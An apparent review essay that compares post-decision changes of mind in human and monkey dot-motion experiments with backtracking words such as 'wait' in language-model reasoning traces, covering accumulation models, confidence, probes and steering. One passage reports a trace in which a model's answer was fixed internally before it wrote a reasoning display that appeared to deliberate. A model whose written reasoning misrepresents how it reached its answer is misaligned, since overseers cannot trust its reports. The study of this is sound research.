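# Changes of mind after a decision, in primates and in the written reasoning of language models

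## What counts as a change of mind in a brain and in a reasoning trace

In the study of decisions, a change of mind is the reversal of a choice to which a person or animal has already committed. Neuroscientists want to know what prompts these reversals, because they can happen when the person or animal has seen nothing new. Researchers have asked a similar question about reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. Words like "wait" and "hmm" are common in these traces, and after them the model rechecks a step or, less often, replaces its answer. Researchers disagree about whether anything inside the model has changed at those points.

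In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) showed three people a patch of moving dots, some drifting together to the left or right and the rest moving at random. Each person reported the direction by pushing a handle to a left or right target, and the dots vanished as soon as the handle left its starting position. Usually the hand went straight to a target. On some trials it started towards one target, then turned midway and ended at the other, although the screen had shown no dots since the movement began.

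*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a written reasoning trace in which the model Olmo 3 32B Think works on a mathematics competition problem. The problem asks for the smallest possible size of a certain set of integers. The model finds nothing smaller than 107, the correct answer, and writes that it thinks this is the answer. It then writes, "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller", and goes back to reconsider its first assumption. "But" works here as "wait" does in many other traces, and Cheng and colleagues count both as backtracking words. Any such word is a revision marker, meaning a word that signals reconsideration, whether or not a revision follows.

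### Evidence and confidence in a person

In the standard account of the dot task, the dots give only weak, noisy evidence of their direction at any instant, so the brain adds up the evidence over time. The running total for one direction over the other is called the decision variable, and the person commits to a choice when it reaches a certain level, called the bound. A higher bound makes choices slower but more accurate.

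This explains a first choice but not a reversal. Resulaj and colleagues added the time signals take to get from the eye to the decision and the time the command takes to reach the arm. In their task these delays totaled 300 to 400 milliseconds, so when the hand starts to move, the brain still has about a third of a second of dot motion that played no part in the choice. In their model, the brain keeps accumulating this evidence after the decision. If the total reaches a second bound, on the opposite side, before a deadline, the hand turns.

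In this framework, confidence is the estimated probability that the choice is correct. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, derive it from the balance of accumulated evidence and the time the decision took. Time matters because evidence that accumulated slowly probably came from weak motion, which misleads people more often. Their participants had four targets instead of two, so one reach reported both a direction and high or low confidence. The scoring made it worthwhile to report high confidence only when the chance of being right was above two-thirds. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right over the chance of being wrong), that threshold is ln 2, or 0.69. The model's estimated thresholds for the four participants were slightly higher, at probabilities between 0.71 and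 0.78.

People also swerved from one confidence target to the other without changing their choice of direction. These confidence revisions outnumbered reversals in every participant. Counting only reversed choices would therefore miss most of the revisions people made after deciding, and the same may be true for a model that writes "wait" and then keeps its answer.

### Tokens, activations and training

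A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) write these probabilities as a policy π(aₜ | a₍<ₜ₎, q), the probability of the token aₜ given the question q and all earlier tokens.

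These probabilities give two measures of uncertainty. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. A token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with probability 0.99 contributes about −0.01. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures uncertainty at a single step. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the model spreads probability over more candidates.

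The model turns the text into the probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers that each layer produces for each token are called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to extract information from the activations, such as the answer the model is going to give. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen direction to the activations, and see how the output changes.

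Pretraining on a large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Fine-tuning then trains it on chosen examples. For reasoning models these are often traces that another model wrote, and the new model learns their phrasing as well as their methods. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a procedure now known as zero-RL. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a set of rules rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags around the reasoning. Training then favoured attempts according to how far their reward exceeded the group's average. No part of the reward depended on reconsidering, yet "wait" suddenly became more common during the run, which the developers called an "aha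 moment". The full R1 model was first trained on thousands of conversational example traces, then went through reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

A trained model may therefore write "wait" because it copied the word from traces it was trained on, or because training kept the word when attempts that contained it tended to succeed.

### The comparison, item by item

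Commitment is easy to identify in the dot task because the handle either has or hasn't left its starting position. But van den Berg and colleagues stress that commitment ends deliberation only for the purpose of starting the movement, and that deliberation otherwise continues. Reversing also requires the arm to travel further, and *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* reports that physical effort affects how people change their minds.

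A trace has no such moment, so researchers have to define one. Cheng and colleagues use the answer proposal, a sentence that contains an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop within a couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" qualifies, but "Maybe the answer is X" doesn't. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses candidate answers, which are steps that arrive at the quantity the question asks for, and calls the text between two successive candidates a reflection.

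A result from Kang and colleagues suggests that a model is committed to a candidate answer once it has written one, but it provides little evidence about problems on which the model wavers. They cut traces off at a candidate answer, closed the reasoning and let the model answer. The final answer matched the candidate in more than 99.5% of cases. However, they had kept only traces that ended correctly and in which the right answer came up more than six times, and one would expect agreement in such traces.

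A model that writes "hmm", rechecks and returns to its original answer of 107 has not changed its mind in the sense shown by the hand movement, though its confidence may have changed. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count a reasoning shift only when a cue such as "wait" comes with a change of strategy.

The two cases differ most in where the later evidence comes from. The model has processed the whole question before it writes its first word, so a trace has no equivalent of dot motion still on its way from the eye. But the model can work out more as it writes, because each new token brings another run through the layers, and each run can use any intermediate results already written. Similarly, someone who adds up a column of figures a second time has better grounds for trusting the total, even though the figures have not changed.

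The dot task is a poor model for that, and Resulaj and colleagues say their account would need elaborating to cover changes of mind that depend on memory or on a new decision policy. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* offers a closer parallel. Its participants were told to respond only once the stimulus had gone, yet they still reversed about 3% of their choices, mostly more than 450 milliseconds after it disappeared, by which time any signal in transit should have arrived. People may also detect their own errors through a separate process, a second-order signal that partly bypasses the evidence behind the choice. Fleming (2016), in *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, suggests that continued accumulation and separate error detection could both be at work. A model might likewise compute further or evaluate the answer it has just written.

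A person reports confidence by giving a rating or picking a target. Researchers have several methods for measuring a model's confidence, and they don't all measure the same thing. Cheng and colleagues measure stated confidence. They append the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after each proposal and average the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use probes that assign a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question, and they also cut traces short and force the model to pick a letter. Such a probe estimates which answer the model will end up giving, which differs from the chance that the answer is right, because a model might be certain to answer B when B is a guess.

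Entropy is an even poorer match. It can be high because a model gives similar probabilities to "so" and "thus", even when it gives nearly all the probability to one value for the number that follows. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the entropy of a proposal sentence and whether it was the last proposal in its trace.

### Where the analogy is loose

A reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input, so every token after a written "wait" depends on it, whereas a swerve of the hand doesn't change the dots being judged. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves, argues that "wait, let me reconsider" pushes the following tokens towards other lines of reasoning even if no doubt lay behind the phrase. If so, the word could come before the uncertainty, the reverse of the human order. The essay also denies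 that models have any representation of changing one's mind, which is a claim about activations and needs measurements to settle it.

A model's response to its own earlier text also depends on which model the prompt attributes it to. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that could see their first answer tended to stick to it. This tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. The models then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when they could see it and 31.3% when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

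The model may also never have committed to anything. Writing "the answer is 107" takes only a few tokens and doesn't bind the model to that answer. Or the model may have committed much earlier than the text suggests. Boppana and colleagues describe a trace on the meaning of "New World Order" in which their probe gave over 90% to one option before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. The end of a trace can be ambiguous too. Cheng and colleagues noticed that some traces end in resignation, with the model writing about how much time it has spent and settling for the answer it has. A person who stops at a deadline might do the same, but stopping at a confidence bound wouldn't produce this.

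### Two readings and what they predict

On the revised-uncertainty reading, written reconsiderations express a change in the model's internal confidence or preferred answer. Cheng and colleagues start from a version of this reading. They hypothesize that a model represents its confidence and stops reasoning once that confidence is high enough, which is similar to reaching a bound in the human model. On the learned-style reading, the markers are habits of wording from training and are largely independent of confidence. The main support for this reading comes from *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which traced "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that it nearly always comes from the training text. The two readings lead to different predictions for several kinds of evidence.

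| Evidence | Revised uncertainty predicts | Learned style predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of traces | Markers gather where the answer is in doubt, and some lead to a new one | Markers go on after the answer has settled |
| Planted errors | Markers follow errors more often than correct steps | Markers follow both about equally |
| Training history | The problem matters more to the marker rate than the training text does | The rate depends on whether the training text contained the word |
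| Activations | Internal confidence is low or shifting around markers | Internal confidence has little relation to markers |
| Steering | Higher internal confidence makes markers rarer | Higher internal confidence leaves their rate alone |

In the planted-error test, Kou and colleagues give a model two versions of a partial solution, one correct and one with a single wrong calculation, and check whether a marker such as "wait" appears within the next two sentences. HR is the share of faulty versions followed by a marker, FA is the share of correct versions followed by one, and z converts a proportion into standard-normal units. Sensitivity is then d′ = z(HR) − z(FA), and the criterion is c = −½[z(HR) + z(FA)]. A model that writes "wait" 30% of the time in both versions has a d′ of 0, as it would if the word were a pure mannerism. A model that writes it after 60% of errors and 20% of correct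 steps has a d′ of about 1.1. A lower c means that the model writes the marker more readily whether or not there is an error, so a model can double its use of "wait" without getting any better at catching mistakes. A high d′ would be evidence against pure habit, but it wouldn't show that an internal estimate of confidence produced the marker.

Some uses of "wait" may reflect revised uncertainty and others learned style. Even a learned word can express real doubt, since people also learn "wait" from others and still say it when they have doubts. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts occurrences by whether they fall before or after the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps. Those before the jump tend to extend or redirect the reasoning, which fits revised uncertainty better. Those after it mostly introduce a double-check of a result the model already has, which fits learned style better.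 At least some reconsiderations do accompany an internal shift. In one trace from Boppana and colleagues, on Python syntax, the model first leaned towards the answer that holds for Python 2. It then identified the question as being about Python 3, and the text and the option the probe ranked highest changed at about the same time. A single trace shows that this can happen, but not how common it is.

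Most of these predictions can't be tested from a chat window. Counting markers requires the full trace, and probing or steering requires the activations, which only someone running the model can record. Researchers therefore rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Boppana and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, and saved activations from every layer at every token. Cheng and colleagues used three models of 32 billion parameters. Questions about origins also require the intermediate stages of training, so Kou and colleagues used the OLMo-3 family, for which all those stages are public. Closed models may well behave differently, and outsiders can't run the same tests on them.

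## Behavioural experiments on people who reverse a choice

Most of the evidence on how people reverse a choice comes from the moving-dot task and similar tasks. Researchers record what the screen showed, when the person committed, and where the hand ended up, so they can check whether a reversal came from evidence that arrived too late to affect the first choice.

### How the dot task detects a reversal

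Resulaj and colleagues set the difficulty of each trial by changing the coherence of the dots, which is the probability that a dot moves in the true direction instead of reappearing at a random place. Coherence ranged from 0% to 51.2%. A mirror hid the person's arm and displayed two targets 20 centimetres from the starting point. People could watch the dots for up to two seconds before moving, and then had roughly half a second to reach a target. Resulaj and colleagues asked them to be as fast and accurate as they could, and told them after each trial whether their choice was right. Each of the three participants did at least 500 practice trials and then 1,500 test trials.

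A hand rarely travels in a straight line, so the researchers needed a rule to tell reversals from wobbles. They measured the area the hand swept on the side opposite its final target, and counted anything above 0.1 square centimetres as a change of mind. They tried the rule on 400 trials in which every dot moved the same way, where people should have had no reason to reverse. It picked out two, both obvious lapses with areas at least three times the threshold. So the rule gives few false alarms, though it could miss a slight swerve.

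Most reversals corrected a mistake. All three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start, and the improvement was greater than chance would explain. Resulaj and colleagues plot the reversal rate for each coherence but don't give an overall figure. The most common reversals corrected wrong first choices at intermediate coherence.

In later experiments, how often people reversed a choice varied a lot with the set-up. In the version of the task used in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, people reversed on 1–5% of trials when reversing took the least effort. This was less often than in the original experiment, probably because these people balanced speed and accuracy differently. Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022) found a much higher rate, 23.9%, in *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information*. Their four participants judged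 which of two flickering grey squares was brighter, and the squares stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds after the first response. With this extra evidence, accuracy rose from 67% to 80%.

### Tracing reversals to late evidence

Even when the coherence is fixed, the random dots drift a little more to the left at some moments and a little more to the right at others. Resulaj and colleagues used these chance fluctuations to find out which parts of the display people had acted on. They measured the motion in each display with a filter and subtracted the average for trials of the same coherence and direction, which left only the fluctuations. They then averaged the fluctuations over trials, counting them as positive when they favoured the person's first choice. This average should be close to zero at any moment when the motion has no influence on the choice.

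In the first 150 milliseconds of the display, fluctuations in the motion favoured the direction that people first chose. Fluctuations in the last few hundred milliseconds before the hand moved were only weakly related to that choice. When people reversed their choice, the early motion had supported the first choice less strongly, and the late motion favoured the direction they switched to. A slip of the hand or a second look at evidence already used would not produce that link with late motion. But these results are averages over many trials, so some reversals may have had another cause.

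People in this task choose when to stop watching, which might affect the evidence they use. In a second experiment, Resulaj and colleagues therefore fixed the moment of the first choice. People heard five beeps, half a second apart, and had to start moving on the fourth. The dots appeared between 0.2 and 2 seconds before that beep. Again, first choices followed the early motion and reversals the late motion.

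### The accumulation model

In the model that Resulaj and colleagues fitted, the decision variable x starts near zero. In each short interval Δt it changes by μΔt plus random noise with variance σ²Δt. The drift μ is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and it is proportional to the coherence. The bounds for the two directions are at +B and −B. If x starts at exactly zero, the drift is towards +B and σ² = 1, two formulas follow:

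- probability that the first choice is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μB))
- average decision time = (B/μ) tanh(μB)

After the commitment, x continues from the bound, and the person reverses if it moves back far enough before the deadline. Resulaj and colleagues estimated the distance needed for each person at between 1.5 and 2 times B. A distance of B would bring x back to zero, and 2B would take it to the opposite bound. So people reversed only once their evidence had turned against the first choice, though not by as much as a fresh decision would have required. Two of the three people used all the evidence in transit, and the third used about two-thirds of it.

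In a simplified example, the bounds are at +1 and −1, the drift is 1 per second towards the correct bound, and the noise variance is 1 per second. The person commits with 0.4 seconds of evidence still to be added, and reverses the choice if that evidence changes the sign of the total.

1. The first choice is correct with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88.1%, and wrong 11.9% of the time.
2. The remaining 0.4 seconds add 0.4 to x on average, with a variance of 0.4 and therefore a standard deviation of 0.63.
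3. After an error, x starts from −1 and ends at −0.6 on average. It finishes above zero, which corrects the error, 17.1% of the time.
4. After a correct choice, x starts from +1 and ends at 1.4 on average. It finishes below zero, which spoils the choice, 1.3% of the time.
5. Corrections therefore happen on 2.04% of all trials and spoiled choices on 1.18%, so accuracy rises from 88.1% to 88.9%.

People are about thirteen times as likely to reverse an error as a correct choice. Yet more than a third of reversals change a correct choice to a wrong one, because far more of the initial choices are correct. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that is usually right the first time.

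The people in the experiment followed a stricter rule than this. If x has to get halfway to the opposite bound at some point in the 0.4 seconds, which is close to the most lenient of the three fitted criteria, then 6.8% of errors and 0.3% of correct choices reverse. Reversals fall from 3.2% to 1.1% of trials and accuracy reaches only 88.6%, but nearly three-quarters of the reversals are now corrections.

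The model also explains why corrections peak at intermediate coherence. To reverse an error, x has to change a lot within a few hundred milliseconds, and weak motion seldom changes it enough. Strong motion would, but people rarely make errors when the motion is strong.

How often people reverse a choice also depends on how quickly they decide. In the simplified case, raising the bounds from ±1 to ±1.5 lengthens the average decision from 0.76 to 1.36 seconds and reduces reversals from 3.2% of trials to 0.3%, with 95.3% of first choices correct. Two of the original participants repeated the task after being told to go more slowly, and they made better first choices and fewer reversals. Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012), in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, tested 14 people with two or four possible directions of motion, and those who responded faster on average reversed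 more often. Having four options instead of two made first choices slower and less accurate but didn't significantly change how often people reversed.

### The cost of turning back

Someone who cared only about being right would do best to follow the policy in the simplified case, using all the remaining evidence and switching whenever the total changes sign. Resulaj and colleagues tested this policy against their data and found that it predicted too many reversals. It also predicted that people would reverse only after processing all the evidence, whereas some turned early in the movement. The researchers suspected that people were weighing accuracy against the effort of redirecting the arm.

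*Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* reports a direct test on four people. The experimenters placed the targets at angles of 15, 30 or 45 degrees, so a reversal required a longer detour in some blocks than in others. In a fourth condition, the handle resisted movement across the gap between the targets. A virtual wedge just beyond the starting point forced the hand to pass on one side or the other, which made the first choice unambiguous.

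Three of the four people reversed less often as the targets moved apart, by up to 90%. Their first choices were about as fast and as accurate as before, so the effort affected only what they did after committing. The resisting handle made no significant difference, perhaps because the force was too weak. The results don't show whether people demanded more evidence before turning or gave themselves less time to collect it, because either change makes reversals rarer. How often people reverse depends partly on how much effort a reversal takes, so someone who rarely reverses may still have had doubts.

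### Confidence with and without a reversal

The four-target task of van den Berg and colleagues detects some of those doubts, because people could swerve to a different level of confidence as well as to a different direction. For each direction, the low-risk target gave 1 point for a correct choice and took away 1 for an error, while the high-risk target gave 2 and took away 3. If p is the probability of being right, the high-risk target earns more points on average when 2p − 3(1 − p) is greater than p − (1 − p), which is when p is above the threshold of two-thirds.

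Six people took part, and the analysis covers four. The researchers left out one person who couldn't judge the motion and another who reported high confidence on 95% of trials. They also dropped the second half of the fourth person's data, in which nearly every report was of high confidence. The table gives the share of trials with each kind of change.

| Participant | Trials | Confidence only | Direction only | Both | Any change |
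|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,022 | 4.97% | 2.57% | 1.30% | 8.83% |
| 2 | 9,023 | 2.78% | 1.31% | 0.40% | 4.49% |
| 3 | 9,018 | 1.38% | 0.49% | 0.17% | 2.03% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 4.26% | 2.40% | 1.62% | 8.28% |

On trials with a change of any kind, people earned between 0.72 and 1.12 points more on average than they would have if they had kept their first choice. Reversals of direction corrected errors more often than they turned correct choices into errors in all four people, though the difference for the third person could be due to chance.

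People decided faster and were more often right when they initially reported high confidence. Three of the four were also more confident in their errors when the motion was strong, even though strong motion should make a mistake easier to notice. This would make sense if people judge their confidence partly by how long the decision took, because strong motion speeds up wrong decisions as well as right ones.

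### Why elapsed time matters

If every trial were equally hard, people could not judge their accuracy from how long they took to decide. The log-odds of being right would be 2μx/σ², which depends only on the total evidence accumulated, x. In the simplified case, the log-odds at the bound are 2, an 88.1% chance of being right, whether the decision took a fifth of a second or five seconds.

Now let the difficulty vary. Suppose that half the trials have a drift of 1 and the other half are pure noise, with the "correct" answer assigned at random. The person doesn't know which kind of trial this is, but a slow decision makes noise more likely. With a noise variance of 1, a total of x after t seconds counts in favour of each possible drift μ in proportion to e^(μx − μ²t/2). For a decision at the bound x = 1, the probability of being right works out as

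(1 + e^(1 − t/2)) / (2 + e^(1 − t/2) + e^(−1 − t/2)).

That is 72% for a decision after 0.3 seconds and 64% for one after 2 seconds. The total is the same in both cases, but someone with a threshold of two-thirds should report high confidence in decisions made within about 1.4 seconds and low confidence in slower ones.

Van den Berg and colleagues used a richer version with two totals, one for each direction. Because the totals share only part of their noise, one may be far behind or nearly level when the other reaches its bound, and a smaller gap lowers confidence. The model bases confidence on both this gap and the elapsed time. Versions that used only one of the two fitted the first reports much worse in all four people. The full model still has flaws, such as predicting too much confidence when the motion is weakest.

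### How confidence changes after the choice

After the hand starts moving, the model keeps updating the log-odds with evidence that was still being processed. The final log-odds determine which of four targets the hand reaches: high confidence in one direction, low confidence in that direction, low confidence in the other, or high confidence in the other. The same process can therefore change either confidence or choice. It changes confidence more often because moving from high to low confidence takes less contrary evidence than crossing the midpoint into the other direction.

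The chance fluctuations in the dots support this account. The late motion had favoured people's first choice when they moved from low to high confidence, and the other direction when they moved from high to low. It had favoured the other direction even more strongly when they reversed their choice.

The table shows that people who reversed their direction usually kept the same level of confidence. Evidence alone doesn't explain this well, because a total that has only just crossed the midpoint should leave a person unsure. Van den Berg and colleagues attribute the pattern to effort, since changing both direction and confidence meant moving the hand diagonally across the workspace. In their fitted model, people also needed more evidence to reverse than was required to bring the total just past the midpoint, and those who had started with low confidence needed more evidence to switch to high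 confidence than they would have needed to choose it initially.

These revisions complicate a common way of studying self-evaluation, in which researchers ask for a choice first and a confidence rating afterwards. If the rating separates right choices from wrong ones better than the evidence behind the choice would allow, they may infer a second-order signal. Van den Berg and colleagues imitated this procedure by pairing each person's first choice of direction with either the first or the final confidence report. Final confidence separated correct choices from errors better in all but one of the 19 comparisons, and 13 of the differences were individually reliable. Because the later report reflected more evidence, one continuing process could explain the difference. The same explanation may apply when someone asks a language model for its confidence after it has written more text.

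Confidence also seems to draw on evidence from after the decision when people are less hurried. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula*, gave a mouse-controlled dot task to patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains. The patients took 1.43 seconds on average to start moving. For 13 of the 15 patients, a model in which confidence used evidence from after the decision fitted better than one in which it used only evidence up to the decision. The first model read out confidence 0.3 seconds after the decision on average. However, the dots stayed on the screen during the response, so some of the later evidence was new, not just seen before the decision and processed after it.

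### Evidence from before the choice

In the original model, x is always at the bound when a person commits. So for trials of equal difficulty with the same first choice, only later evidence should affect whether the person reverses, not how x reached the bound.

Turner and colleagues found that evidence seen well before a person commits to a choice also affects whether they reverse it. The squares in their experiment changed brightness at random every 13 milliseconds, so they could examine the effect of each frame separately. When the first frame strongly favoured the choice a person went on to make, the person was less likely to reverse it, and slower to do so if they did. That frame appeared far too early to still be in transit when the person committed, so reversals don't depend only on evidence in transit at that moment.

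They fixed the model by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. In their version, the brain takes a snapshot of the first frame, which biases the rate of accumulation for a while and then fades. Some of the bias can therefore outlast the first choice. Evidence from 200 to 400 milliseconds after the start predicted reversals better than evidence from the first 200, and the first frame was not the main influence. The finding changes one assumption of the accumulation model but keeps continued accumulation.

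### Reversals when no evidence is left

The accumulation model does not easily explain the reversals in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, where people responded only after the stimulus had gone. These reversals mostly followed slow first responses. If evidence still being processed at the first response caused them, they should mostly follow fast responses, because less of that evidence can remain the longer someone waits after the stimulus ends.

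Atiya and colleagues explain these reversals with a simulated brain circuit in which a separate group of neurons monitors how uncertain the decision is. Uncertainty is high on slow trials, and signals from the monitoring group can then push the decision circuit towards the other option. These signals would be second-order, since they respond to the state of the decision and not directly to the stimulus. Some of the cases may have a simpler explanation, which is that people can start moving their hand before they have settled on an answer. This seems most likely on slow, difficult trials, and it would look like a reversal even though the person had never committed.

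In *Perceptual change-of-mind decisions are sensitive to absolute evidence magnitude*, Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues made both squares brighter while keeping either the difference or the ratio between their brightness levels the same. The extra brightness gave no information about which square was brighter, but people made faster and less accurate first choices, and when they changed their minds they took longer to do so. The original accumulation model, an earlier version of the uncertainty circuit and a third model, based on competing groups of neurons, all failed to reproduce the full pattern.

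The best fit came from a model in which each option has its own total, the totals suppress each other, and each total gradually leaks away. Albantakis and colleagues also needed competition between totals to fit their data with two and four options, and a race between independent totals did not fit. Accumulation still continues after the decision in these newer models, but the single running total of the simplified case is probably too simple.

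### When confidence affects later evidence

In van den Berg and colleagues' account, confidence reflects the evidence so far and does not affect how people treat later evidence. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, tested whether it does. Their participants watched a patch of moving dots for 350 milliseconds, chose a direction and rated their confidence. They then saw a second patch and chose again. The second patch always moved in the same direction as the first, so it was always worth using.

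Confidence normally rises with accuracy, which makes it hard to study the effect of confidence alone. To separate the two, Rollwage and colleagues used displays in which some dots moved in the true direction, some in the opposite direction and the rest at random. The share moving the wrong way was 5% in one condition and 15% in the other, and they adjusted the number moving the right way so that people were equally accurate in both. In the first experiment, with 28 people, average confidence was 2.4 percentage points higher in the 15% condition, which also had more dots moving the right way, while accuracy and response times were essentially unchanged.

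Among the 28 people tested, those whose confidence rose more tended to show a larger drop in reversals, with a correlation of −0.69. This is fairly indirect evidence that confidence caused the drop, but the correlation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy and response time, and they found it again in two further experiments.

Confidence might prevent reversals in two ways. A confident person might begin the second patch with x closer to the bound for the first choice, which could be rational, since high confidence often reflects strong earlier evidence. Or the person might accumulate the new evidence at a different rate depending on whether it agrees with the first choice. In this task that would be a mistake, because the second patch was always informative.

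Rollwage and colleagues ran a second experiment to tell the two mechanisms apart, since they predict different patterns of response times. The 23 participants could give their final answer as soon as they were ready. The best of ten models included both mechanisms, with the larger effect on the rate of accumulation. People accumulated evidence from the second patch faster after a confident correct choice and more slowly after a confident error.

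A bias like this can make reversals harmful. If the drift in the simplified case fell to zero after an error and stayed at 1 after a correct choice, only 5.7% of errors would be reversed instead of 17.1%. Reversals would then spoil more choices than they corrected, and accuracy would fall to 87.6%, below the 88.1% that people would get by never reversing. Some newer models allow for such a bias. For example, the model in *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* gives evidence after the choice its own rate, which can be biased for or against the decision.

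In the third experiment, Rollwage and colleagues looked for the same bias in brain activity. They recorded 25 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. They trained a classifier to use activity during the first patch to predict whether a person would choose left or right, then applied it to activity during the second patch. The researchers used how steeply the classifier's output moved towards the true direction as a measure of the rate of accumulation. Steeper slopes went with faster, more accurate and more confident final choices, as one would expect if the slope reflects accumulation.

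After high-confidence choices, the slope was steep when the second patch agreed with the first choice and nearly flat when it disagreed. This difference was reliably larger than after low-confidence choices. This analysis showed no shift in the starting point, but a second analysis, which compared all moments of the two patches with each other, showed that the brain represented the first choice earlier during the second patch when confidence was high.

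The second patch always moved in the true direction, so it contradicted the first choice only when that choice was wrong. Someone who misread the first patch because their attention had wandered might have followed the second one poorly for the same reason, with no bias towards their earlier answer. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because wandering attention would more naturally go with low confidence than with high. A second patch that sometimes moved in the false direction would separate the two explanations, because it would also contradict some correct choices.

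## Recordings from monkey and human brains around a choice

A change of mind shows in behaviour only when the hand turns, but brain recordings can follow the decision variable, or something close to it, before anything moves. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* that the monkey work is limited because monkeys usually answer with an eye movement, and the most studied neurons stop firing once that movement begins. Most monkey evidence therefore concerns confidence and wavering before the report, and most evidence about what happens afterwards comes from people.

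### Confidence in parietal neurons

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, gave two monkeys a way to show how sure they were. A monkey watched moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds, waited more than a second, and then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. A correct answer earned a drink and a wrong one earned nothing. On half the trials, a third target appeared during the wait, at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at it always earned a drink, about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. If we ignore the short time-out that followed errors, a monkey would get the most to drink by taking this sure bet whenever its chance of being right was below 80%.

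The monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials that didn't offer it, at almost every combination of strength and duration. Learning which displays were hard could explain the first result but not the second. The second also held when the experimenters replayed identical dots, so the monkeys must have been using something internal that varied from trial to trial.

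Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons, one at a time, in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron responds most when the animal plans to look at a particular part of the screen, and the experimenters placed one target there. Firing rose when the monkey was going to choose that target and fell when it was going to choose the opposite one. When the monkey later took the sure bet, firing had settled between these two levels before the sure-bet target appeared, when the monkey couldn't yet know whether that option would be available. On these trials, the firing rate differed from its usual value for a choice of either target by about a fifth of the neuron's rate before the motion started.

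The firing rates on sure-bet trials were significantly less spread out than they would be if their in-between average came from mixing high rates on some trials with low rates on others. The link between firing rates and bets also remained after the researchers subtracted the average response to each strength and direction of motion, so it didn't arise only because hard displays affect both the neurons and the bets.

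These signals came before the monkey reported anything, but it may already have decided by then. The dots had disappeared, and the accumulation of evidence may have reached its bound even earlier. The experiment shows that neurons involved in the choice also carry information about confidence in it, but not how that confidence changes after the monkey commits.

*A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) examined neural activity closer to the moment of commitment. In van den Berg and colleagues' model, confidence depends partly on how far the losing total is behind the winning one. The winning total is always at its bound when the decision is made, so neurons representing the losing side should carry more information about accuracy than those representing the winning side.

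To test this, Zylberberg and Shadlen reanalysed eight sessions of recordings from two monkeys that could answer as soon as they were ready, with 54 to 203 LIP neurons recorded at once in each session. They trained a classifier to predict whether a choice was correct from neural activity 150 to 50 milliseconds before the eyes moved. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly picked correct choice above a randomly picked error. The classifier reached 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.57 for a classifier that used only eye position. Contrary to the prediction, the neurons' activity was more informative about accuracy when they represented the winning side.

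Only the average firing rate of the neurons on the winning side ended at the same level across decisions. Some neurons fired more after strong motion and quick decisions, while others fired more after slow decisions, and these differences cancelled out in the average. The mean rates of the two groups, two numbers per trial, predicted accuracy as well as the full set of neurons did. The neurons' activity also distinguished slow decisions from fast ones with an AUC of 0.85, so the brain could take elapsed time into account without a separate clock.

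The classifier's output resembled human confidence in several ways. For example, it fell as decisions got slower, and for decisions of equal length it was lower after errors. But these monkeys never reported their confidence, so we can't tell from the recordings whether they used this information. The result also concerns the last moments before a report, when the average firing rate was just reaching its final level, so it doesn't directly apply to later revisions.

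### Wavering before the report

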